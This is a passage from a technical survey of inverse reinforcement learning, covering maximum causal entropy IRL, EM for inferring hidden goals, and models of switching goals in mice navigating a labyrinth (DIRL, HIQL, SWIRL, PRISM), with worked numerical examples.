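where $Z(\theta)$ adds up the numerator over all paths. The multipliers play the role of reward weights. Two paths with equal reward are equally probable, and one more unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable.

The observer still has to find $\theta$. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is $\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta)$, and the derivative of $\log Z$ is the model's expected feature count. The gradient is therefore the observed counts minus the expected ones:

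$$\nabla_\theta L = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\,f(\tau)$$

If drivers average 10 miles of motorway per trip and the model predicts 14, the gradient for that feature is $-4$, and the next update lowers its weight. When actions have deterministic outcomes, this problem has no inferior local optima, so gradient ascent can start anywhere. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, but dynamic programming computes the expected counts without listing every path.

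The way a Boltzmann policy plans affects whether it matches a distribution normalised over whole paths. If there are three equally good routes and two share their first road, the path distribution gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann policy that plans with an ordinary maximum splits evenly at the first junction, so the lone route gets one half and the others get a quarter each. Planning with the softened maximum gives each route one third again, because it makes the shared road worth $\log 2$ more than the other road.

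### Why random transitions need the causal version

The formula above assumes that the agent chooses its path, but when transitions are random, the agent chooses only its actions. The 2008 method handles this approximately, by multiplying each path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions. Gleave and Toyer show how this can go wrong, using the example of an agent that can either take a safe route to a goal or try a shortcut. The shortcut has a 50% chance of reaching the goal, worth 1, and a 50% chance of an outcome worth $-100$.

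Without discounting, the safe path has weight $e^1$, the lucky shortcut $\frac12 e^1$ and the unlucky shortcut almost zero. The approximation therefore predicts that the agent tries the shortcut a third of the time and nearly always gets lucky. In effect, it treats the agent as able to choose the lucky outcome, with a penalty of $\log 2$ in reward. The shortcut's expected value is $-49.5$, and a Boltzmann agent with $\beta=1$ that knew this would take it less than once in $10^{21}$ attempts.

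Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fix the problem by changing which entropy they maximize. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions so far:

$$H(A\,\|\,S)=\sum_t H(A_t\mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1})$$

Causal entropy leaves out the randomness of outcomes and doesn't let future states influence earlier actions. Maximizing it under the same matching constraints yields the soft Bellman equation and the Boltzmann policy with $\beta=1$. The gradient is still observed minus expected counts, and the two versions are the same when transitions are deterministic. The causal version also has the smallest worst-case log-probability loss among models that match the counts and predict each action from what has happened so far.

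The method was tested on five simulated helicopter flights in which a noisy controller tried to hover. The controller built from the learned costs did at least as well as the demonstrations when measured by the true costs. A margin-based method did poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal.

### Adding a goal that lasts for the whole path

Now suppose that each path has one of several hidden goals, each with its own weights $\theta_g$ and prior probability $\rho_g$. When transitions are certain, the probability of path $i$ is a sum over goals:

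$$p(\tau_i)=\sum_g \rho_g\,\frac{\exp\big(\theta_g\cdot f(\tau_i)\big)}{Z_g}$$

The responsibility of goal $g$ for the path, written $q_i(g)$, is that goal's term divided by the whole sum. Differentiating the log-probability of all the paths gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_g}\sum_i\log p(\tau_i)=\sum_i q_i(g)\Big(f(\tau_i)-\mathbb{E}_g[f]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_g[f]$ is the expected count under goal $g$. This is the earlier gradient with each path weighted by its responsibility. At a solution, the expected count for each goal equals a weighted average of the observed counts:

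$$\mathbb{E}_g[f]=\frac{\sum_i q_i(g)\,f(\tau_i)}{\sum_i q_i(g)}$$

A driver who is sometimes in a hurry makes three trips between the same two places, with 10, 8 and 0 miles of motorway. If the responsibilities of "hurry" for these trips are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the expected motorway distance under the model for that goal must be $(9+4.8+0)/1.6$, or about 8.6 miles. Under the model for "no hurry", it must be 3.0 miles. The middle trip contributes to both figures because the observer isn't sure whether the driver was in a hurry.

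The constant $Z_g$ differs between goals, so leaving it out when inferring the goal can change which goal appears most likely. An observer who only ranks routes to a known destination can ignore it, because it is the same for every path with the same goal, start and end.

Destinations make this plain. Let $Z(x\to g)$ be the sum of exponentiated rewards over all paths from $x$ to destination $g$. If a driver has gone from $A$ to $B$, then

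$$p(g\mid \tau_{A\to B})\;\propto\; p(g)\,\frac{Z(B\to g)}{Z(A\to g)}$$

The reward already collected between $A$ and $B$ is the same for every destination, so it cancels. The denominator is each destination's normalizing constant. Because $-\log Z$ behaves like a softened travel cost, the ratio measures how much closer the driver has come to each destination.

Suppose the stadium is 10 units of cost from $A$ and 7 from $B$, while the station is 4 from $A$ and 6 from $B$. The driver has moved towards the stadium and away from the station. With equal priors, the numerators alone give the station a probability of 73%, because it is nearer to $B$. Including the denominators changes the odds to $e^{3}$ to $e^{-2}$, or about 148 to 1, in favour of the stadium.

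### Where is the taxi going?

Ziebart and his co-workers applied this to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They assumed that all drivers weigh road types, speeds and turns the same way wherever they are going, so they used one set of weights for every destination. Their later system, PROCAB, also included features for time of day and traffic reports.

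When the destination was known, PROCAB's predicted routes shared 82.6% of their distance with the routes drivers took, compared with 72.5% for the fastest route. In a harder test, Ziebart and colleagues hid the destinations of 1,881 withheld trips and measured how many kilometres the predicted endpoint was from the true one after different fractions of each trip. They compared PROCAB with a Markov model that learns turn frequencies for each destination area, and with Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers take efficient routes across a grid.

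| Method | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, 20×20 grid | 9.69 | 8.99 | 8.23 | 7.66 | 6.94 | 6.40 |
| Predestination, 80×80 grid, average | 8.69 | 7.27 | 5.28 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| PROCAB, most probable endpoint | 11.18 | 8.63 | 6.63 | 5.44 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| PROCAB, average endpoint | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |

PROCAB's advantage over Predestination is clearest early in the trip and disappears by 60% of the way through. Both systems used the same prior over destinations for each starting point, so the prior can't account for the early lead. But PROCAB's average endpoint does better on this score than it would on a count of correct goals. If a driver is equally likely to be heading for the airport or the university, the average is a point between them, which may not be anyone's destination. PROCAB's single most probable endpoint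 is a worse prediction than the Markov model's after 10% of the trip.

The prediction error is still more than 3 km with 90% of the trip complete, probably in part because taxi drivers visit far more places than most people do. The true endpoints are also uncertain, because software has difficulty telling a brief passenger drop-off from a long red light.

Ziebart and colleagues also tried an easier version with five known destinations. In one example, a westward start nearly ruled out the three destinations to the east, but the choice between the remaining two depended mainly on how often drivers went to each. Better cost estimates would not help much, since the first part of the trip is a reasonable way to reach either one.

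Neither study estimated goals and weights jointly. Both learned the weights from complete trips with recorded endpoints, and the destination was hidden only during prediction.

### Clustering demonstrations by intention

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, remove the labels from the training data too. Their observer has a set of trajectories, each produced with one of at most $K$ intentions, and has to find both the reward function for each intention and the trajectories that belong to it. They use EM:

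1. Start with $K$ random reward functions and a prior probability for each.
2. In the E step, compute the probability of each trajectory under each reward function, multiply by the prior, and rescale to get responsibilities.
3. In the M step, set each prior to the average responsibility of its cluster. Then refit each reward function to all the trajectories, weighted by their responsibilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

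Their preferred M step uses gradient ascent to increase the weighted log-probability of the observed actions under a Boltzmann policy with $\beta=0.5$. This avoids the problem of the missing constant because the action probabilities in each state already sum to one.

The first test of the clustering used a 5×5 grid with puddles. One simulated expert avoided the puddles on the way to the goal and another ignored them. EM sensibly grouped all 12 unlabelled trajectories, five from the first expert and seven from the second. Some paths were ambiguous, since an expert who ignores puddles may happen to miss them, and EM divided these between clusters. With $K$ set to 5, the algorithm returned two distinct policies and three copies. This offers some reassurance about setting $K$ too high, but the test was a single, very small problem, and people matched the clusters to the experts by hand.

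In the second test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, which differed in whether the driver avoided collisions and whether they stayed on the road. The learner grouped these drives into $K=6$ clusters, then received a new drive in one of the styles. It computed the probability of each cluster given the new drive, averaged the clusters' reward functions weighted by those probabilities, and planned using the averaged reward function. This worked better than learning from the new drive alone or pooling all the drives as if they had one goal.

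The averaging step assumes that the inferred rewards share a scale. With $\beta$ fixed, the algorithm infers smaller rewards for a more erratic driver, so that driver's preferences get less weight in the average. The driving test scored the reward the learner earned, so it is a better measure of how useful the clusters are than of how many drives the algorithm labelled correctly.

### How far EM can be trusted

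EM guarantees that the probability of the observed data does not fall from one round to the next. The reason is visible in a way of splitting the log-likelihood that Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, write out for their own version of the problem:

$$\log p(\text{data}\mid\theta)=Q(\theta,\theta_t)+C(\theta,\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the current parameters. $Q$ is the expected joint log-probability of the data and hidden variables under the current responsibilities. $C$ is the cross-entropy between the current responsibilities and those implied by $\theta$. It is smallest at $\theta=\theta_t$, so changing the parameters from $\theta_t$ cannot lower it. Therefore, if the M step raises $Q$, the log-likelihood rises by at least as much.

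This holds as long as the M step doesn't lower $Q$, even if it doesn't find the best $\theta$. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also tried IRL methods that optimize something other than $Q$ in the M step, and the guarantee doesn't cover those. On the driving task, the two likelihood-based methods did best of the seven they tried.

EM can converge to a fit that does not have the highest possible likelihood. With one goal and deterministic transitions, the likelihood has a single peak, but with several hidden goals it can have many. If all $K$ reward functions start out identical, every trajectory has the same responsibilities and every refit returns the same reward function, so the $K$ functions remain identical. Random starting values avoid this problem but can still lead to a fit that merges two real goals and splits a third. The usual precaution is to run EM from several starting points and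 keep the fit with the highest likelihood.

### When part of the record is hidden

Maximum entropy IRL needs observed feature counts to match, and a hidden variable leaves some of these unknown. Wang, Schuurmans and Zhao (2012), in *The Latent Maximum Entropy Principle*, replace the missing counts with the model's own expectations. If $y$ is the visible part of the data and $z$ the hidden part, the constraint becomes

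$$\sum_{y,z}P(y,z)\,f(y,z)=\sum_y\tilde p(y)\sum_z P(z\mid y)\,f(y,z)$$

where $\tilde p(y)$ is the observed frequency of $y$. The unknown distribution $P$ now appears on both sides, which makes the problem much harder than the original one. For models of the exponential form used above, EM finds distributions that satisfy the constraint. Wang and colleagues generate several such candidates and keep the one with the highest entropy, where maximum likelihood would keep the one that makes the data most probable. In their experiments, the entropy rule generally gave better estimates from small samples.

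The mixture of goals fits this scheme if $z$ is the goal and the features record which goal was active and count motorway miles separately for each goal. The constraint then gives the weighted averages derived earlier and the rule that each goal's prior equals its average responsibility.

Robotics researchers first used the idea to handle hidden behaviour rather than hidden goals. *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, by Bogert, Lin and colleagues, considers a robot that is out of the observer's view for part of its route. The E step uses the current policy to estimate what the robot did while out of sight, and averages the feature counts over those possibilities. The M step is ordinary maximum entropy IRL on the completed counts. *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion*, by Bogert and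 Doshi, extends the method to several robots.

Shahryari and Doshi go further by treating the whole trajectory as hidden. Their observer is an intruder who wants to slip past a patrolling robot and can only hear it. Loudness falls with the square of the distance, so a fading sound suggests that the patroller is moving away. The E step weights each possible trajectory by how well it explains the sounds and by how probable it is under the current policy. This takes the patroller's plan into account, which guessing each position separately from the loudness would not. There are too many trajectories to sum over, so the E step samples them, and the likelihood may therefore fall between rounds by chance. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) extends the causal version to noisy observations, again with EM.

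All these robots have a single reward function, and the observer cannot see them clearly. An observer who doesn't know the goal and sees only part of the path can put both the goal and the unseen part of the path into $z$, but this makes the sum in the E step larger and probably creates more local optima.

### The same likelihood in economics

Economists reached the same model by assuming that people don't make mistakes. In a dynamic discrete choice model, each action $a$ has an extra payoff $\varepsilon_a$, called a shock, which the agent sees but the observer doesn't. The agent always takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon_a$. For example, a commuter may take the slow road because they have heard about an accident on the fast one.

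If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, then averaging over them gives the Boltzmann policy with $\beta=1$. If they also have mean zero, the expected value of the best action equals the log-sum-exp term in the soft Bellman equation.

Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, prove that when the reward is linear in the features, maximum causal entropy IRL is equivalent to John Rust's nested fixed point algorithm from the 1980s. The two methods have the same policy and the same gradient. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour whether an odd choice was a slip or had a good reason the observer couldn't see, although the difference matters to anyone who wants to help the agent.

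Rust's algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL both solve the planning problem again after every change to the reward. The economists Hotz and Miller (1993) reduced this computation by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and using them to approximate the long-run values. Sanghvi and colleagues explain that most of the computation then happens once, before the reward updates begin. The approximation can make the inferred reward less accurate, but repeating the procedure with the improved policy converges to Rust's answer if the first estimate was close enough. This usually takes fewer than ten rounds.

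Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, add hidden types to this approach. A type serves as a latent goal, since people of different types may value the same action differently. The E step computes the probability that each person belongs to each type. The method then re-estimates the choice probabilities for each type, weighting every observation by those type probabilities, and refits the payoff parameters. It therefore estimates the hidden types and the policy parameters together, without fully solving the planning problem in every round. Because the long-run values come from estimated choice probabilities, EM's guarantee may not fully apply. In simulations, the method was fast and estimated the parameters precisely. It also allows a person's type to follow a Markov chain, so the goal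 can change partway through the record.

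## Goals that change during an episode

Clustering whole trajectories, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did, gives each trajectory a single goal. But a thirsty mouse that enters a labyrinth, drinks and goes home has had at least two goals, and a single reward function will describe neither half of the trip well. The observer therefore has to infer both the rewards and when the goal changed.

### A Markov chain over goals

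In the usual model, the goals follow a Markov chain with switching probabilities $P(z'\mid z)$, and each goal $z$ has its own reward function $r_z$. Ke and colleagues call this a hidden-mode Markov decision process, with the latent goals as the modes. The observer chooses the number of goals $K$ in advance, often by comparing scores on held-out data.

The observer computes the policy for each goal by solving the Bellman equation with that goal's reward alone. The model agent therefore plans as though its current goal will last forever. A mouse that explores near the exit because it will soon want to go home doesn't fit this assumption.

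The Markov chain also restricts the distribution of goal durations. If the agent keeps its goal with probability 0.9 at each step, a goal lasts ten steps on average, and the chance that it ends at the next step is 10% whether it began one step ago or fifty. This describes thirst poorly, because an animal's thirst is more likely to end the longer it has been drinking.

### One round of EM on a corridor

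With $K$ goals and $T$ steps there are $K^T$ possible sequences of goals. For three goals and 500 steps, that is about $10^{238}$. The forward-backward pass computes the responsibilities without listing them, using two quantities:

$$F_t(z)=\pi_z(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{z'}P(z\mid z')\,F_{t-1}(z')$$

$$B_t(z)=\sum_{z'}P(z'\mid z)\,\pi_{z'}(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\,B_{t+1}(z')$$

$F_t(z)$ measures how well goal $z$ at step $t$ fits the actions up to and including that step, and $B_t(z)$ measures how well it fits the later actions. The forward pass starts from the prior probability of each goal times its policy's probability for the first action, and the backward pass starts from $B_T(z)=1$. The responsibility of goal $z$ at step $t$ is $F_t(z)B_t(z)$ divided by the sum of that product over all goals. The environment's transition probabilities cancel, as before. The amount of computation grows as $TK^2$,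 which is only 4,500 for the example above.

In the corridor with a possible goal at each end, the agent steps towards its goal 88% of the time. Suppose it now keeps its goal with probability 0.9 at each step, and both goals are equally likely at the start. It moves right, right, left.

| Step | Move | Probability of the right-hand goal, given the moves so far | Given all three moves |
|---|---|---|---|
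| 1 | Right | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 2 | Right | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 3 | Left | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The forward pass gives the first column of probabilities. After one step to the right, the right-hand goal has a probability of 0.88. The possibility of a switch lowers this to $0.9\times0.88+0.1\times0.12$, or 0.80, and the second move then raises it to 0.97. Another possible switch and the step to the left bring it down to 0.49.

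The backward pass uses later steps to revise the estimates for earlier ones. An agent that wanted the right-hand goal at step 2 would go left at step 3 with probability $0.9\times0.12+0.1\times0.88$, or 0.20, compared with 0.80 for an agent that wanted the left-hand goal. The left move is therefore evidence that the goal had already changed by step 2, and the probability that the agent still wanted the right-hand goal at that step falls from 0.97 to 0.88.

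EM then refits the parameters. The same two quantities give the probability that the agent had any particular pair of goals at neighbouring steps, and the new switching probability is the expected number of switches from $i$ to $j$ divided by the expected number of steps spent in $i$ before the last one:

$$P(j\mid i)\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\sum_{t<T} p(z_t=i,\,z_{t+1}=j\mid\text{record})}{\sum_{t<T} p(z_t=i\mid\text{record})}$$

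In the corridor, the agent kept its goal with probability 0.93 between steps 1 and 2, and 0.60 between steps 2 and 3. If both goals share one probability of persisting, its new value is the average of these two, 0.77. The expected share of steps towards the current goal is $(0.92+0.88+0.51)/3$, which is coincidentally also 0.77. The inferred cost of a step must fall from 1 to about 0.61 to produce that share.

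The probability of the three moves rises from 0.079 to 0.114, as EM guarantees. But an agent moving at random would produce them with probability 0.125, so three moves are far too few to justify a model with two goals.

An observer who wants to label every step with a goal can choose the most probable goal at each step separately, or the most probable sequence of goals. Ke and colleagues use the Viterbi algorithm to find the most probable sequence. In this example, that sequence is right, right, right, although the left-hand goal is slightly more probable when step 3 is considered alone.

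### The same maze, cut up in two ways

The recordings by Rosenberg and colleagues have become a common test for models of changing goals. They cover ten thirsty mice and ten that were not thirsty and had no water port in the maze.

Researchers have divided these recordings differently, which affects what they can find. Ashwood and colleagues grouped the thirsty mice's trips by similarity and kept 200 of them, each about 20 one-second steps long, and Zhu and colleagues also used 200 short trips. Ke and colleagues divided the full sequence of visited nodes into 238 stretches of 500 steps, and Sheng and colleagues did the same. The short trips were chosen to be alike, while the long stretches include much more of the wandering, which took up 90% of the animals' time in the maze according to Rosenberg and colleagues.

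### Weights that drift

In dynamic IRL (DIRL), a model by Ashwood and colleagues, the weights on a few fixed goal maps drift over time. Each weight equals its previous value plus a small random change with variance $\sigma^2$. The team fits the model by alternately improving the maps with the weights held constant and improving the weights with the maps held constant. Both steps increase the log-probability of the observed actions, but the map step also penalizes large map values, and the weight step penalizes abrupt weight changes.

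Sharing maps across time reduces the number of parameters. A separate reward for each of 127 nodes at each of 20 steps would need 2,540 parameters, while two maps and their weights need 294. The method still has to solve a planning problem for every time step because the reward is different at each. Fitting about 4,000 maze decisions took 20 minutes on a laptop. The team says the method needs over a hundred trajectories.

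Two maps were enough for the thirsty mice. One has a high reward at the water port and the other at the entrance, which leads home. A third map just repeated the water map. The weight on water starts high and declines, and after about six seconds home becomes more rewarding than the port. For the mice that weren't short of water, the method returned a home map and an "explore" map, which rewards many nodes throughout the maze and makes home unattractive.

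All the trips share one set of weights, so in the model every mouse has the same mixture of goals six seconds into a trip, whatever it has done so far. The trips therefore had to be similar, and DIRL is unsuited to a long record in which a mouse switches between goals on its own schedule.

### Switches without memory

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), by Zhu and colleagues, uses a Markov chain and a forward-backward pass, as in the corridor example. Its method of refitting the rewards is distinctive. When the environment's transitions are known, it solves a set of linear equations for each goal, which avoids repeated planning.

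This shortcut works because HIQL allows a separate reward for every action in every state, and such a reward can reproduce any table of action probabilities. With the softened maximum, setting $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$ gives every state a value of zero and reproduces the policy $\pi$. With the ordinary maximum that HIQL uses, a slightly different reward does the same. The algorithm can therefore estimate how often the agent takes each action under each goal, then compute a reward that reproduces those frequencies. The reward may help a researcher interpret the policy, but it doesn't constrain which policies the model can fit.

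On the 200 short trips, the team chose two goals using a score that penalises extra parameters. A mouse following the "thirsty" policy goes straight to the port, while one following the "tired" policy goes to the entrance and stays there. The mice were more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than back again.

The modes of such a model can be strategies rather than goals. Zhu and colleagues also applied HIQL to nine mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water at any time. They found three policies. In "exploitation", the mouse stays with a spout that has just given water and leaves one that hasn't. In "disengaged", it stays after a reward and chooses at random after an error. In "exploration", which usually lasts only a few trials, it tends to switch spouts whether or not it was just rewarded. The mouse presumably wants water throughout, so the hidden variable is better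 described as a strategy.

### Switches that depend on place and recent history

In HIQL, the chance of switching goals does not depend on the mouse's location, even though a mouse that has just drunk at the port has a good reason to switch. In SWIRL (switching IRL), Ke and colleagues let this chance depend on the current location, writing it as $P(z'\mid z,s)$. They also let the reward depend on the last $L$ locations. Because the port shuts after each drop, arriving there may be much more rewarding than staying, which a reward based only on the current location cannot express.

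SWIRL handles this history by treating the last $L$ nodes as one larger state. With $L=2$ there are nominally $127^2$, or 16,129, states, but most are impossible because the mouse only moves between neighbouring nodes. The rest of the method is EM, with gradient steps to refit the rewards. SWIRL takes 15 to 30 minutes on a data-centre GPU for $L=2$, and two to three hours for $L=4$.

The team first tested SWIRL on simulated agents in a 5×5 grid, where water gave a reward only once per visit. They compared versions with and without each kind of history. Only the versions with location-dependent switching reliably identified when the agent was seeking water or home, and only the full version recovered the rewards accurately. The simulated agents followed the full version's assumptions, which gave it an advantage. It still did reasonably well after the team scrambled up to 30% of the states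 and actions in the training data.

In the labyrinth, SWIRL with $L=2$ found three modes: water, home and exploration. Water segments usually end around a visit to the port, and home segments around a visit to the entrance, although the model was not given either location in advance. The simpler versions switched rapidly between modes and produced some "water" segments in which the mouse never reached the port. In the exploration mode, the reward on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.7 for arriving at the port, 1.0 for leaving it and 0.4 for staying there, which makes sense for a port that has just shut.

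Longer histories predicted the held-out movements better still, but hardly changed the segments. Allowing a fourth mode mostly divided exploration into two similar parts.

Ke and colleagues also compared inferred rewards with dopamine levels. They fitted five modes to recordings of mice in an empty arena, for which other researchers had measured dopamine. The correlation between inferred reward and dopamine level ranged from 0.04 to 0.48 across the modes, which modestly supports treating some of them as motivational.

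### A recurrent network in place of the chain

A fixed window still leaves out anything that builds up slowly, such as fatigue. The Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model (PRISM), which Sheng and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces the Markov chain with a small recurrent network. At every step, the network updates a running summary of the record and outputs a weight for each goal, which is the context weight $f_k$ in the earlier formula for the responsibilities. EM alternates between training the network to match the responsibilities and refitting the rewards with the same kind of linear equations as HIQL.

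PRISM has no backward pass, so once it has fitted its parameters, a later action cannot change the responsibilities at an earlier step. In the corridor, this would leave the probability of the right-hand goal at 0.97 for step 2, even after the agent turned back. In exchange, the work per step grows with $K$ instead of $K^2$. With so few goals this saving is small, and most of the running time goes into refitting the rewards.

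| Model | How the goal changes | What the fit maximises | Reported cost | Maze data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIRL | Weights on goal maps drift | Log-probability of actions, minus penalties on large map values and abrupt weight changes | 20 minutes on a laptop | 200 similar trips of about 20 steps |
| HIQL | Markov chain | Probability of actions, summed over goal sequences | Work grows as $TK^2$, plus linear equations for the rewards | 200 short trips |
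| SWIRL | Markov chain that depends on location | As for HIQL | 15–30 minutes on a data-centre GPU ($L=2$) | 238 stretches of 500 steps |
| PRISM | Recurrent network | Expected log-probability of actions and goals, minus penalties on rapid changes | About 5 minutes on a laptop GPU | 238 stretches of 500 steps |

To test whether PRISM can use a long history, Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that gets frustrated. The agent heads for one corner of a grid, and each barrier it meets raises its chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. A Markov chain over two goals cannot represent the number of barriers met. PRISM's inferred probability of giving up tracked this hidden count, and PRISM had the highest held-out score of the methods tested, just ahead of HIQL.

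The team also measured how much worse the recovered policies perform than the true policies when scored by the true rewards. Lower values are better in this table.

| Method | Number of rewards | Error for "goal" | Error for "abandon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2 | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Same reward solver, no switching | 1 | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 1 | 5.32 | 6.67 |

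In Sheng and colleagues' figures, PRISM has the lowest error only for "abandon", where its lead over HIQL is only slightly larger than one standard deviation. A single reward fitted with the same solver has lower error for "goal", although they write that PRISM is best under both goals. Zhu and colleagues found in a similar grid that the policy from a single reward was closer to the "goal" policy than to the other one. Dividing the data between two goals may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat on the more common goal while improving the estimate for the rarer one.

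### A network that receives the action it should predict

In the labyrinth, PRISM with three goals recovers the same water, home and exploration modes as SWIRL. Its average log-probability per step on held-out data is −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL with $L=2$. If these are natural logarithms, PRISM gives a typical move a probability of 52% and SWIRL 48%. Sheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the learned history.

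Another explanation is that the network's input at each step includes the action that the mouse takes at that step. A fair prediction must fix the weights on the goals before the move. At the junction described earlier, mice seeking water turn left 90% of the time and mice going home turn left 20% of the time. With equal weights, a fair prediction gives a left turn a probability of 0.55 and a right turn 0.45. A network that receives the turn as input could put all its weight on water after a left turn and all its weight on home after a right turn. The model would then be scored as if it had given a left turn a probability of 0.9 and a right turn 0.8. These add up to 1.7, so they aren't probabilities of the next action.

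Training may push the network in this direction. In the same example, a left turn multiplies the odds of water by 4.5, so equal weights become a responsibility of 82%. The network then learns to output 82% when given this junction and a left turn. In the next round, the policy multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, which gives 95%, and the round after that gives 99%. If the policies are held fixed and nothing restrains the network, EM counts the same turn as new evidence in every round, whereas the forward-backward pass counts each action once.

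How much this matters for the reported score is unclear. The penalties on rapid changes limit the effect in the labyrinth, because they discourage the weights from following every turn. A version that used a transformer instead of the recurrent network scored only −0.87, the same as a model with a single goal, so receiving the action doesn't guarantee a high score. Sheng and colleagues also mention preliminary experiments with a variant in which the chance of a switch depends on the previous goal and the previous observation. Its score was comparable, though its reward maps were harder to interpret. That score is the best sign that the improvement is at least partly real, but they give no figures for it.

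The comparison also favours PRISM because the PRISM experiments include SWIRL only with $L=2$, and Ke and colleagues found that SWIRL predicts better with $L=3$ or $L=4$. The result would be much easier to interpret if PRISM were rerun with only the current location and earlier actions as input and compared with SWIRL using a longer history.

The concern is greater for PRISM's other large experiment, on videos of people remotely operating a robot arm. There the penalties are zero, and the held-out score rises from −1.81 with two goals to −0.82 with six, without levelling off. The score could have risen because the operators really had that many goals, or because a network that receives the action had more policies to choose from. With four goals, the segments do correspond to recognisable phases: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making minor adjustments.

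### Sudden switches or slow drift?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that animals' goals change in steps, because HIQL predicted the mice's held-out trips better than DIRL did. HIQL also improved much more with extra goals, and this advantage remained after a penalty for its extra parameters. But the two methods differ in more than how goals change. HIQL has a free reward for each action at each node, whereas DIRL has one per node and map, and they fit their rewards with different algorithms.

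In a simulation from the same paper, an agent in a 5×5 grid switched abruptly between two goals, as HIQL assumes. HIQL predicted the agent's actions better than DIRL even when both methods were limited to one goal and so could not model switching. With two goals, DIRL's error for the agent's initial goal was about half of HIQL's (2.97 against 5.58, at DIRL's best setting), although DIRL did poorly on the other goal. HIQL's better predictions in the maze are therefore weak evidence for sudden switches.

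DIRL's smooth curves are equally weak evidence for drift. Suppose every mouse switches from water to home in a single step, at a random moment between the fourth and eighth second of its trip. The share of mice still seeking water then falls in a straight line over those four seconds. Because DIRL uses the same weights for all trips, it would tend to represent these sudden switches as a gradual decline. HIQL's inferred goals also change gradually when Zhu and colleagues average them over 200 trips.

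SWIRL provides better evidence that particular events trigger changes of goal. It predicted held-out data better when switching could depend on location, and its segments tend to end at the port or the entrance. The experiment makes this likely, since the port shuts after one drop and the mouse then has a reason to leave at once. Tiredness or boredom might change the mouse's goals more slowly. But all versions of SWIRL assume sudden switches, and neither Ke and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues include DIRL in their comparisons on the long stretches. A direct test would use the same form of reward and the same fitting algorithm for sudden and gradual changes, and let each trip have its own drifting weights.

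A model with drifting weights exists for individual recordings, but it describes movements. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, first posted in 2025, builds policies out of shared components, or motifs. It first learns the motifs from how actions change the state, then fits the weights that best explain the animal's actions. On recordings of freely moving mice, the weights follow a random walk, and several motifs, such as moving forward and sniffing, can be active at once. This model matched human labels better than three alternatives, including one that assigns a single label to each moment.

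That result suggests that movements blend into one another, which is compatible with a goal that changes suddenly. The method also refits its weights to each test recording, with 64 weights per video frame, so a close match is less surprising than it would be for a model with a few goals. For the labyrinth, the current version of the paper takes SWIRL's three modes as given and fits one set of weights to each. Most motifs serve mainly one mode. The labyrinth analysis therefore offers no independent evidence of gradual change. Training on a laptop GPU takes about an hour for the labyrinth and eight hours for the freely moving mice.

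Work on mice without an assigned task suggests that they pursue distinct goals. In *Spontaneous behavior is a succession of self-directed tasks*, Weinreb, Kannan and colleagues (2026) argue that the animals organise their behaviour into tasks they set themselves. Datta Lab's *Why is my mouse doing that?* (2026) describes the method as a new version of MoSeq, the lab's software for dividing behaviour into short units, and says that it identifies states lasting seconds to minutes. MoSeq is designed to describe behaviour with discrete states, so finding them in its output is weaker evidence for sudden change than finding that they agree with independent measurements would be.

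An agent's goals may switch during an episode and also change more slowly with experience. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents an IRL framework in which rewards can either switch or change gradually. In mice hunting crickets, the framework identified a small set of objectives that the animals switched between during a trial. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, it tracked how their rewards changed as they learned. In both cases, the fitted models predicted held-out actions and generated long stretches of behaviour that reproduced key features of the animals' performance.

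Learning makes the comparison harder, because a mouse may act differently when it discovers a route, even if it still wants the same thing. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their mice gained knowledge of the maze in sudden steps, and could date each step to within a few minutes. An observer who assumes that the mouse already knows the maze may mistake such a discovery for a change of goal. Ashwood and colleagues' clustering happened to exclude roughly the first 25 trips of each animal, which removes much of this problem. Ke and colleagues used data from the whole night and assumed that the mice acted optimally for their current reward, reasoning that the animals had learned the best route to the water within the first hour.

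## Variational methods for goals and policies

EM computes a probability for each goal but only a single best value for the parameters, so the goal probabilities don't account for the chance that this value is wrong. In the corridor example, the agent went right three times and left once. If $\beta$ is either 1 or 0.25, EM selects 0.25 and gives the right-hand goal a probability of 0.73. The exact probability, which allows for both values, is 0.83.

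Variational inference gives a distribution over the parameters as well. The observer chooses a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member closest to the true posterior.

### The evidence lower bound

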